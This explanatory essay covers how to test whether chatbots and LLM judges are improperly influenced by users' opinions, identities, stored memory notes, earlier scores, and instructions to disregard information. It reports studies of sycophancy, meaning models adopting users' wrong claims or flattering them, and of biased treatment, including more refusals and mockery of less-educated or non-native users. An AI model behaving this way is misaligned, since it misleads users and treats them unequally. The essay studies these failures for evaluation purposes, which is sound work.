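Szeider suggests that the ratings may be wrong, or that the description may have changed something inside the models that the ratings correctly reflect, much as a placebo can really reduce a patient's pain. Either way, the ratings are weak evidence of progress on the task. The same might happen if a clinic asked its chatbot how confident it was in a diagnosis just after a tool returned the words "calibration complete".

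### When removal changes nothing

Removing the information is a much better guide than the model's own account, but it can't detect every use. Suppose the patient writes "I think it's the weeds", and this raises the model's probability of diagnosing a plant reaction from 80% to 95%. Without his guess, at least three of four runs would still give that diagnosis about 82% of the time, so Zhou and colleagues' rule would usually call the guess non-influential. They acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it. Their definition also classifies a suggestion as non-influential if it drives the model to an answer other than the one suggested.

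Comparing probabilities instead of answers would reveal both effects. This is difficult when the model is already almost certain, because its probability can hardly rise. The tester can then weaken the other evidence, for instance by deleting the mention of weeding from the message, and see whether the guess changes the answer.

Information can also look unused because something else would have had the same effect. Suppose the patient and the nurse both suggest shingles, and either suggestion is enough to produce that diagnosis. Removing only one doesn't change the diagnosis, so neither seems to matter, but removing both does. With ten pieces of information there are 1,023 combinations to remove, so testers can rarely try them all.

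Randomness can cause the opposite error. Suppose the chatbot diagnoses shingles 15% of the time whether or not the patient suggests it. If it diagnoses shingles after he suggests it, there is an 89% chance that at most one of four runs without the suggestion will give the same diagnosis. The suggestion would then count as influential under the rule, although it had no effect. This is probably less of a problem with the trivia questions that Zhou and colleagues mostly used, because a model that has learned the answer gives it nearly every time.

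The table compares the methods on the main failures. It leaves out the model's own account, which is too unreliable to detect any of them.

| Failure | Perturbation test | Counterfactual criterion | Patching or erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy replaces the excluded information | Detects it only if the tester also changes the proxy | Detects it if the causal model is right | May miss it if the model uses the proxy without representing the excluded information |
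| The influence appears only in some surroundings | Detects it only if the test includes them | Forbids it, but checking requires the same tests | Detects it only in the prompts that the researcher runs |
| Two internal effects cancel | Misses it | Detects it only if the criterion covers internal variables | Detects it if the patch changes one effect and not the other |
| The information reinforces an answer the model would give anyway | Detects it only by comparing probabilities | Detects it if the criterion covers probabilities | Detects it only by comparing probabilities |
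| Either of two pieces of information is enough to produce the answer | Detects it only if the tester changes both | Detects it only if the criterion covers changing both | Detects it only if the researcher changes both |

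## Should an answer ever depend on who is asking or what they believe?

If deleting "I think it's shingles" from the patient's message lowers the chatbot's probability of shingles, then his guess had some influence, but that influence wasn't necessarily wrong. Patients who suspect shingles presumably have it more often than patients who don't, so a careful doctor might give the guess a little weight. The patient's name and schooling are not evidence of shingles in the same way. If he asks whether shingles is contagious, the right answer is the same for everybody.

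### What an opinion is worth

*Bayes' rule* determines how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives option A a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. The user then says that the answer is B. This user is right 60% of the time on such questions and, when wrong, is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options.

If B is correct, the user says B with probability 0.6. If another option is correct, he says B with probability 0.4 / 3, or about 0.133. Bayes' rule multiplies each option's starting probability by the matching figure:

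- A: 0.7 × 0.133 = 0.093
- B: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- C and D: 0.1 × 0.133 = 0.013 each

These add up to 0.18, and dividing by that total gives A about 0.52, B one third, and C and D 0.07 each. The user's opinion has more than tripled the probability of B, but A is still the best answer. The result depends heavily on how often the user is right:

| User is right | A | B | C and D, each |
|---|---|---|---|
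| 10% of the time | 75% | 4% | 11% |
| 25% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 52% | 33% | 7% |
| 70% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| 90% | 19% | 75% | 3% |

A user who is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so their opinion should change nothing. If the user does worse than chance, their opinion in favor of B should make B less likely. B becomes more likely than A only if the user is right more than 70% of the time, and 70% is also the model's initial confidence in A.

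The irrelevance requirement should therefore be that a user's belief has no influence beyond its value as evidence. In this example, the belief may raise the odds of B against A by a factor of up to 0.6 / 0.133 = 4.5. If the model moves those odds from 1:7 to 2:1, it has multiplied them by 14, about three times too much. Requiring zero influence is the special case where the factor is 1. The clinic's rule that a guess may not move any diagnosis by more than 2 points suits patients whose guesses are almost worthless as evidence, but it would make the chatbot ignore good evidence from a dermatologist.

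This changes what a perturbation test should check. Near temperature zero, an ideal reasoner would answer A with or without the 60% user's opinion, so a flip to B shows that the model gave the opinion too much weight. At a temperature of 1, the same reasoner would answer B a third of the time with the opinion and a tenth of the time without it, so a test that forbids any change would wrongly fail it.

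In practice nobody knows the factor exactly. Users who are wrong tend to share the same misconceptions. If four in five of those who get this question wrong choose B, the factor drops from 4.5 to about 1.9. The calculation also assumes that the user's opinion adds information the model doesn't already have. If the user got B from another copy of the same chatbot, his opinion adds very little.

### Approval or evidence

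The older explanation of sycophancy is that models learn to seek approval. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, often through a *preference model* that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that both people and preference models gave higher ratings to replies that affirmed the user. Training on such ratings would reward a model for agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

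Newer evidence on the ratings is mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three collections of human ratings. In one collection, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in another collection and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. For invalid moral claims, however, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on replies, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters across five countries. Some ratings do seem to reward flattery, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these collections to see what the models would learn.

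Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose another explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* Models generally revise their answers when the prompt contains new information, and on this view they are sycophantic when they give a user's bare assertion too much weight. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They kept the questions that a model answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a tempting wrong option, the one that another model had rated most plausible.

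They kept the claim fixed and varied who made it. Experts, textbooks and lookup tools changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. When the prompt said a source had been correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, models followed sources with better records more often. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. These results are all in the direction Bayes' rule requires. Following a source with a 90% record can be good reasoning even when it leads to a wrong answer, as the last row of the table shows, so Shapira and colleagues judge a revision by the evidence available at the time. But the user also had some extra influence, since models followed the user more often than they followed a friend or stranger with the same unsupported opinion.

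The researchers then told the models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. Both prompts stated that the score depended only on correctness. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way, although separate checks showed that the models could tell the two situations apart.

This is good evidence against the idea that models agree only when the user is there to be pleased, but weaker evidence about where the tendency to agree came from. If training rewarded agreement over many conversations, the model might agree with users no matter who reads the answer.

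### Less sycophantic or just stubborn

A model can do well on a sycophancy test by never changing its answer. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model had answered incorrectly, and in these the user or a reliable source suggested the correct answer. They made up half the questions in the comparison.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the reliable source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Neither model seems selective. Opus 5 would rank far ahead on a test that counted only deference to users, but it hardly distinguished an expert or a textbook from a user's unsupported opinion. Because half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the source's corrections, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 56% of the user's wrong suggestions and at least 96% of the source's.

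Differences between models may partly reflect how confident each was in its first answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tried to reduce sycophancy within single models, for instance with instructions that mentioned only the user. These attempts also lowered deference to reliable sources, and the reductions in sycophancy and in deference had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models.

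To find out whether the two behaviours share parts of the model, they removed weights from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

1. They collected 512 cases per model in which it had given in to a user's wrong suggestion or unfounded doubt.
2. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if w were zero. The estimate is −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, averaged over the cases, where ℓ is the negative log-probability of the reply.
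3. They set aside the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. That is about one weight in ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57% to 38% and Qwen's from 51% to 29%. Scores on general tests mostly changed little, and zeroing random weights of similar size had almost no effect on either measure.

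The models also became less responsive to claims from experts and other reliable sources, although the selection had used no such claims. When Llama's first answer was wrong and a reliable source gave the correct one, its average shift towards the correct answer, in log-odds, fell by 53%. Its shift towards a user's wrong suggestion fell by only 35%, so the operation reduced its response to useful corrections more than it reduced sycophancy. Qwen did better, with falls of 25% and 42% respectively.

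Repeating the selection using only cases with reliable sources recovered about a third of the same 1,000 weights, compared with 70% to 85% when it was repeated for sycophancy with different examples. The two behaviours therefore overlap only partly inside these models, and it may be possible to reduce one without reducing the other. The pruning had no consistent effect on overpraising users' work or validating their moral views. These may have different causes, and approval-seeking could still explain them.

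### Measuring only the excess

An ordinary before-and-after test measures the whole effect of a user's opinion, including whatever part is warranted. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate the warranted part from the rest by asking for a probability in three versions of a prompt. The first gives evidence but no opinion, the second adds that a named person expects a certain outcome, and the third replaces that person with "I". Their *descriptive measure* is the change in log-odds from one version to the next.

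The middle version, which gives a named person's opinion, helps separate the weight a model gives the user from the weight it gives any opinion. In one set of tests, only Llama 3.2 3B gave the user much more weight than the named person. Going from no opinion to the user's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.40 in GPT-4o mini and by 0.55 in Llama. In GPT-4o mini, the named person's opinion already accounted for 0.32 of the increase. In Llama, that person's opinion slightly lowered the log-odds, and replacing the name with "I" raised them by 0.62. The comparison is imperfect because a user may know more about his own case than a stranger does, in which case his opinion would deserve more weight.

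The *normative measure* compares the model's answer with what its own probabilities imply. The researchers ask the model how likely an outcome X is, and how likely the evidence E would be with and without X. Bayes' rule then gives

P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)P(not X)].

They measured how far the model's stated probability was from P*, and whether adding the user's opinion increased that error. The effect depended on which way the model was already wrong. When Llama 3.2 3B already gave the evidence too much weight, agreeing with the user raised the typical error by 0.21. When it gave the evidence too little weight, agreeing lowered the error by 0.09, because the two mistakes partly cancelled.

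This benchmark leaves out the user's opinion, though. Suppose the evidence makes an outcome 80% likely, and a user who is right 60% of the time on such yes-or-no questions expects it to happen. The correct probability is then 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86%. BASIL's normative measure would count the extra 6 points as an error, so it measures consistency with the rest of the evidence, not how much the user's opinion is overweighted.

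Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) use paired nudges in *SWAY*. They add a sentence such as "It is certainly the case" to a question, then replace it with "It is certainly not the case". If P⁺ and P⁻ are the shares of questions that the model answers with yes after each sentence, the score is

S = log₁₀[(P⁺ + τ) / (P⁻ + τ)],

where τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A model that says yes 80% of the time after the first sentence and 20% after the second scores 0.6. One that ignores both scores 0.

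Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on moral conflicts posted to Reddit, comparisons of two answers, and debate questions. On the Reddit posts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. More certain wording generally had a larger effect, especially in commands that began with "Consider that". Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly negative average on the debate questions, meaning it tended to contradict the user.

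The size of S depends on which answer is counted. If a model says yes to 99% of questions after one nudge and 90% after the other, S is 0.04 when calculated from the yes answers, but 1 when calculated from the no answers (1% and 10%). Mistral's highest score, 5.97, mostly reflects the choice of τ, because the model had almost never picked one of the answers when nudged away from it. Like any test that compares two nudges only with each other, S also misses cases where both push the model the same way.

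An instruction that included the words "Do not be sycophantic" did not reliably reduce sycophancy. On the debate questions, it lowered some models' scores, though not to zero, but it raised Llama 4 Scout's score and made Claude Haiku 4.5 disagree with users more. It helped least when the user sounded most certain.

A longer prompt with ten examples was more effective. In each example, the model identifies the user's suggestion, works out what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, consults general knowledge, answers as if there had been no suggestion, and then decides. For the most certain nudges, this prompt reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. It lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's to −0.37, meaning that Haiku said yes more than twice as often after "certainly not" as after "certainly". Part of the improvement may come from letting the models reason, since the short instruction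 had required a one-word answer.

The models still gave both yes and no answers with the longer prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one tested for this, still responded to explicit evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić don't count the user's certainty as evidence, which is reasonable for contested debates, where there may be no correct answer. On factual questions, though, people who say they are certain are probably right more often than people who say "maybe", so a model that scored exactly zero would be ignoring useful evidence.

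### The same question from different people

For most factual questions, a user's sex or nationality isn't evidence for any answer (an evidence ratio of 1 to 1), so it must have no influence. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether users' names influenced replies from OpenAI's models in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first messages of real conversations, generated new replies as if the user had a different name, and had a language model compare the replies.

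Random variation can look like bias. Suppose a model suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name. If we pair a response to a woman with a response to a man, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering in 25% of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another 25%. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse rate from the rate of harmful stereotypes, which gives zero for this model. Over random English prompts, they found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. The highest rate, above 2%, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo when users asked for a story. They found no significant difference in accuracy or clarity between genders or races.

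These are averages, so stereotypes on some prompts could cancel out reverse stereotypes on others, though the researchers rarely saw reverse stereotypes. The model that compared the replies agreed with human raters less on race than on gender. The tests covered only the first reply, so they would have missed any difference that builds up over a conversation.

The teaching example comes from a real request about "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The user's name may be evidence of which one they mean, since more women than men work in early childhood education, but it isn't evidence of which projects are good. A chatbot that guesses from the name will be right more often but will keep misreading women who study engineering. It can avoid this by asking which one the user meant.

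Explicit descriptions had much larger effects in another study. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers than when there was no biography. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was both foreign and less educated, compared with 3.6% without a biography, and some of its refusals mocked the user's English.

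Those models are long out of date, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their partly machine-written biographies may have exaggerated the effect. Still, the contrast with the name study suggests that testing one cue doesn't show how models will respond to another. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that stating an identity produced stronger differences than subtler cues such as names. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models refused less often when users wrote in African American English or Singlish than when they stated their identity in standard English. A clinic that has tested only names can't assume its chatbot treats all dialects alike.

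Reading only a model's final answers can also hide how much attention it gives to the user's identity. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave models programming problems along with descriptions of the user. References to nationality were 21.6 points less common in the final answers than in the reasoning before them. Such a reference suggests where to run a swap, though it doesn't show that nationality affected the code.

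### Profiles and stored memory

Many chatbots now save facts about a user and add them to later prompts. A saved profile can mix identity with old opinions, so its effect is harder to interpret than that of a name. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of real context from 38 people. Memory profiles produced the largest increases in overly affirmative replies, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the context was invented.

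Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a profile of the user makes models more likely to agree inappropriately, and whether anyone else's profile has the same effect. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement for a particular fictional user, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. The increase appeared in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else changed inappropriate agreement very little.

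Extra text therefore doesn't explain the result, and neither does a description of just any person. The models seem to agree more when the profile fits the claim. Some of this extra agreement could be warranted if a profile contains facts that support what the user says about himself, and a grader with fixed labels for each claim might miss this. Earlier conversation had a smaller effect. Long exchanges about science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, while conversations that revealed a personality, even someone else's, raised it by about 2.

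When memory systems leave out parts of a conversation, they can make a model more likely to follow a user's misconception. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception and the assistant responds. They then asked the model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or notes extracted by one of three commercial memory systems. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one the user's misconception favoured.

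| Context before the question | Science and medicine | Moral judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None (a repeated run) | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Compared with the noise floor in the first row, the effect on science is small and the effect on moral judgments is very large, although most people agree on the moral cases used. Perhaps the models took a stored moral view as a standard the user wanted them to apply. That can't be the whole explanation, because *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that wrong memories also reduce accuracy on questions with objective answers.

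Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to the notes, which often record what the user said but omit the assistant's correction. When the simulated assistant criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, switching on the moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. If the user then admitted the mistake, Mem0's figure dropped to 6.9%. In the clinic, a saved note that "the patient thinks he has shingles" could still affect answers months after a doctor ruled out shingles.

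Deleting every belief from memory would be a poor solution, because correct stored beliefs fixed 72% to 87% of the models' wrong moral judgments and about 40% of their wrong answers on science. A note would be more useful if it recorded who held the belief, on what grounds, and whether anyone had corrected it, so that the chatbot could judge how much to trust the belief.

### Where identity belongs

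Some answers should depend on who is asking. Eloundou and colleagues consider it reasonable to use a stored name to greet the user or fill in a form. The answer to a visa question may depend on the user's nationality. In such cases the user's identity is relevant because the question is partly about the user.

The personal details that should affect an answer often belong to someone other than the person asking. If the correct dose of a medicine is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, a parent asking about a 20 kg child should be told 200 mg, and a parent asking about a 30 kg child should be told 300 mg. The parent's own weight, sex and schooling should not change the answer. A tester can check both requirements by editing the child's details and the parent's details separately.

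Reading level is a reason to change the wording. A patient who says he struggles with medical language should get shorter sentences and fewer technical terms, but the same diagnosis and warnings. The simpler reply may omit detail as long as it doesn't contradict the fuller one or leave out anything he needs to act safely. Simplification can't justify Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results, because the wrong option in a multiple-choice test is no easier to read than the right one.

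It is harder to say whether a chatbot should infer such needs from a name or dialect. Eloundou and colleagues note that adapting to a group might help its members on average, but that names don't reliably reveal a person's group. A chatbot usually doesn't need to guess a user's reading level, because it can ask or the user can request a simpler version.

Expertise affects both how an opinion is worded and how much weight it should get. If a dermatologist and a bus driver describe the same rash without suggesting a diagnosis, the chatbot should give both the same probability for each diagnosis. If each adds "I think it's shingles", the dermatologist's message should raise the probability of shingles more. But the chatbot usually can't check who is a dermatologist, and Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a claimed qualification should get. A clinic could let staff log in with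 verified roles and treat unverified claims as weaker evidence.

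## Can a model disregard what it has been told to disregard?

The clinic's software sends the chatbot a note of the nurse's impression, with an order to disregard it. To find out whether the order works, a tester needs to run each case in three versions, or *arms*. The first arm omits the note, the second includes it, and the third includes both the note and the order to disregard it. If the order works perfectly, the third arm gives the same results as the first.

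Let A, B and C be the average results in the first, second and third arms. The *remaining influence* is

(C − A) / (B − A).

The denominator is the note's effect without an instruction to disregard it, and the numerator is its effect with that instruction. Suppose a model grades essays from 0 to 5, and the note in its prompt is a low score from an earlier grader. The average grade is 4.0 without the note, 3.6 with it, and 3.7 with the note and an instruction to disregard it. The instruction shrinks the note's effect from −0.4 to −0.3, so 75% of the effect remains. A result of 0% would mean that the instruction worked completely, and 100% would mean that it did nothing.

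A negative result means *overcorrection*. If the third arm averages 4.2, the remaining influence is −50%, because the low score now raises the grade. This also violates the requirement, as would avoiding the word "scabies" because the nurse used it.

Testers often compare only the second and third arms, which can mislead them. A rise from 3.6 to 4.2 looks like a bigger success than a rise from 3.6 to 4.0, although 4.0 is exactly right. Without the second arm, a match between the first and third could mean either that the order worked or that the note never mattered. For the same reason, the ratio means little when B − A is no larger than the noise floor. Since A, B and C are averages, a tester should also report the flip rate.

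### AI judges that see an earlier score

Companies often use one language model to grade another's output. If a draft fails, a model revises it and the grader grades it again, sometimes with the earlier score still in its prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the earlier score affects the new one.

The researchers had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt had no history, another said only that the text was a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. They drew that score at random from below 4, so it carried no information about the text. They made about 192,000 calls. The table compares the third version with the first.

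| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. The largest effects, relative to each model's normal variation in scores, were in Llama 3.2 3B (0.71 standard deviations) and GPT-4.1 (0.67). The history mattered least for code reviews, where scores fell by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

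For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 assigned a 93% probability to a score starting with 5 when the prompt contained no history. When the prompt included an earlier score, it almost always gave a score starting with 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Including a history seems to have mattered more than the number in it. But the third version of the prompt also included an attempt number, so Kapetanovic and colleagues can't say which part of the added text caused the change.

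The models weren't necessarily reasoning badly, because the prompt presented the earlier score as genuine, and a low score from a competent grader is evidence that a text has faults. The score should be excluded because of a rule that each grading should be independent, which is similar to the clinic's rule about the nurse's note.

The researchers then used 441 real samples from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with content rules. People had sorted the samples into three categories, and an older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the samples without the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it, so the label blocked 48% of the corrections. For the 219 samples that the classifier had got right, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without the label, but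 it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.18%) when the prompt included it.

### What the warning changed

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried a warning that told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and not let such metadata influence its judgment. They added a fourth arm by including the warning in prompts with no history.

| | No history | History | History and warning | Warning only |
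|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for one summary | 4.25 | 3.82 | 4.04 | 4.50 |
| Old errors corrected | 21.6% | 11.3% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
| Accuracy where the old label was right | 76.3% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

With the warning in both prompts, adding the old label still lowers GPT-4.1's correction rate for the old errors from 29.7% to 22.5%, which is 70% of the label's original effect. The first three arms hide most of this influence because the warning made GPT-4.1 better at the task in general. It raised the correction rate even when there was nothing to disregard, perhaps because it also told the model to rely only on the criteria. As a result, GPT-4.1 corrected slightly more of the old errors with the label and the warning than it did with no history. Comparing only the first three arms therefore gives a remaining influence of −9%, which makes the warning look completely effective.

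The summary shows the same thing more strongly. The three-arm ratio is 47%, but with the warning in both prompts, the history lowers the score by 0.46, slightly more than the original 0.43. On the samples where the old label had been right, the warning worked on average: the wrong label no longer changed accuracy. GPT-4.1 judged 163 of these samples correctly without the label, and 7 of them still flipped to the wrong label when it was shown, but other changes offset these flips.

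The right baseline depends on how the clinic will use the order. If every prompt will contain it, the tester should compare the third arm with the fourth. If the software adds it only when there is a note, the tester should compare the third arm with the first, because the patient should get the diagnosis he would have got with neither the note nor the order. The fourth arm is still worth running in that case, because the third arm could match the first by accident on one set of patients and might not on the next.

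On the summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 without the warning, but made almost no difference with it. Including any earlier score still lowered the grade, however, so a tester who only swapped one earlier score for another would have wrongly concluded that the warning worked. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, instead of warning it, increased the drop on this text from 0.43 to 0.63.

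These tests of the warning covered one model, one summary and one company's data, so they don't show that such warnings generally fail. But both these tests and the mixed results of telling models not to be sycophantic suggest that a developer has to test an instruction on the intended model and task. Kapetanovic and colleagues advise leaving irrelevant history out of the prompt where possible.

### Warnings that give a reason

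A different warning worked much better in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, by Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026). They asked models to check answers that cited internet standards. In 24 cases, a newer standard had replaced the cited one. The model could work this out from the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Some prompts also included a line from an official-looking record, which listed the old standard as still in force because the researchers had deleted the entry for its replacement. Their warning said that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements.

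| Model | Errors caught without the record | With the record | With the record and warning | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 23 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 22 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 5 | 62% |

Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, since it had only eight catches to regain.

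The record also prevented some errors. In another 48 cases, a newer standard had updated the cited one without replacing it, so the citation was still valid, as the record correctly showed. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of these without the record, to none with it, and to 8 again after the warning. Gemini's figures were 6, 0 and 6. These results would show nearly perfect compliance with an instruction to disregard the record, but the warning was only that some entries were missing. Shah and colleagues think the models switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two in each case.

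They suggest that their warning may have had more effect than the one about earlier scores because it named a specific defect and because the evidence against the record was in the same prompt. The instruction "disregard this" alone gives the model no reason to think that the information is wrong.

### Judges and jurors

Reasons seem to matter to people too. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and an instruction to ignore it didn't eliminate the effect, though jurors may comply better if the judge explains the ruling. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes the same analysis as finding that the remaining effect was small but robust. For evidence that favoured the prosecution,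 the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally. Perhaps that last reason is less effective because it doesn't give jurors grounds to doubt the evidence. Similarly, the clinic excludes the nurse's impression without thinking it false.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, found that professional judges also had difficulty disregarding information such as demands that one side had disclosed during settlement talks. But they did better in some cases. According to a blog post, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), 17.7% of judges convicted a defendant when they hadn't heard an inadmissible statement, and 20.7% did so when they had heard it but the court had suppressed it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

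Those two rates correspond to the first and third arms. Without the second, we can't tell how much of the statement's influence the judges managed to disregard. If 78% of judges would have convicted when free to use the statement, only 5% of its influence remained, but if 22% would have, about 70% remained, because the statement had little influence to begin with.

### Telling a model to forget earlier values

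Sometimes the excluded information is out of date rather than persuasive. If a patient's file lists his blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, a model asked for the current value should answer 125. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models long lists of this kind, with 46 categories and 3 to 400 successive values for each, and asked for the latest value in every category. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of values doubled. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category, until the lists became so long that models began giving values that had never appeared. Accuracy declined more slowly in larger models.

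Length alone doesn't explain this. When Wang and Sun kept the list the same and asked about more of its categories, accuracy fell in much the same way. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with 46.

They then inserted an instruction near the end of the list to forget all previous updates to a category. With 100 values per category, this raised accuracy by less than ten points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. The wrong answers now clustered around the instruction and were often values from just before it. Perhaps repeating the category's name made the model more likely to answer from that part of the list. Models that could correctly state where the answer would be were no better at retrieving it.

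A fake conversation worked better than an instruction. Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current values, an invented reply from the assistant, and a user message starting a new task. With 150 values per category, Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well as it had with 30 to 45. But this method weakens the influence of everything earlier, so in the clinic it might lead a model to disregard the patient's allergies along with his old blood pressure. People do much better on this task, and psychologists have found that telling them to forget outdated items reduces the interference. Jurors may therefore struggle to disregard inadmissible evidence more because they believe it than because they remember it.

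These tests ended in May 2025, and newer models may do better, but selective forgetting was still difficult for models in a benchmark published the following year. Qian et al. (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, define *in-context forgetting* as the ability to forget interfering information in a prompt while keeping what is useful, without any change to the model's weights. Their benchmark, ICF-Bench, contains 2,000 conversations. Models did well when there was nothing to forget, but much worse when the conversation included interfering information. Better memory didn't make a model better at forgetting, so a developer can't infer one ability from a test of the other.

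### Does forbidding a word make it more likely?

An order to disregard something often has to name it. In psychology, *ironic rebound* is the tendency to think more about something, such as a white bear, when trying not to think about it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar effect in nine open models. Each prompt introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The researchers then measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token.

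Their main measure of rebound is

Δ = log₂ p − b,

where p is the word's probability and b is its average log₂ probability after the longest 5% of filler texts. A value of 1 means that the word is twice as likely as it is after long filler. Most of the models showed positive values soon after the instruction, especially when the filler was about the same topic. GPT-OSS 20B showed little rebound, and sometimes the opposite.

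This measure doesn't isolate the effect of forbidding the word. Language models tend to repeat words that have just appeared, so "sheep" might be more likely shortly after any sentence about sheep. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would need another arm that names the word without forbidding it. The prompts were also artificial, and a higher probability for one token doesn't mean that the model would use the word in a full reply.

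Mann and colleagues also switched off the *attention heads* of Llama 3 8B one at a time. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Early layers mostly lowered the forbidden word's probability, while some heads in the middle layers raised it. Just 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound.

For the clinic, the cautious choice is to write "disregard the nurse's impression" without repeating the word "scabies". "Do not mention scabies" would also be the wrong instruction because it tells the model to keep the impression confidential rather than disregard it.

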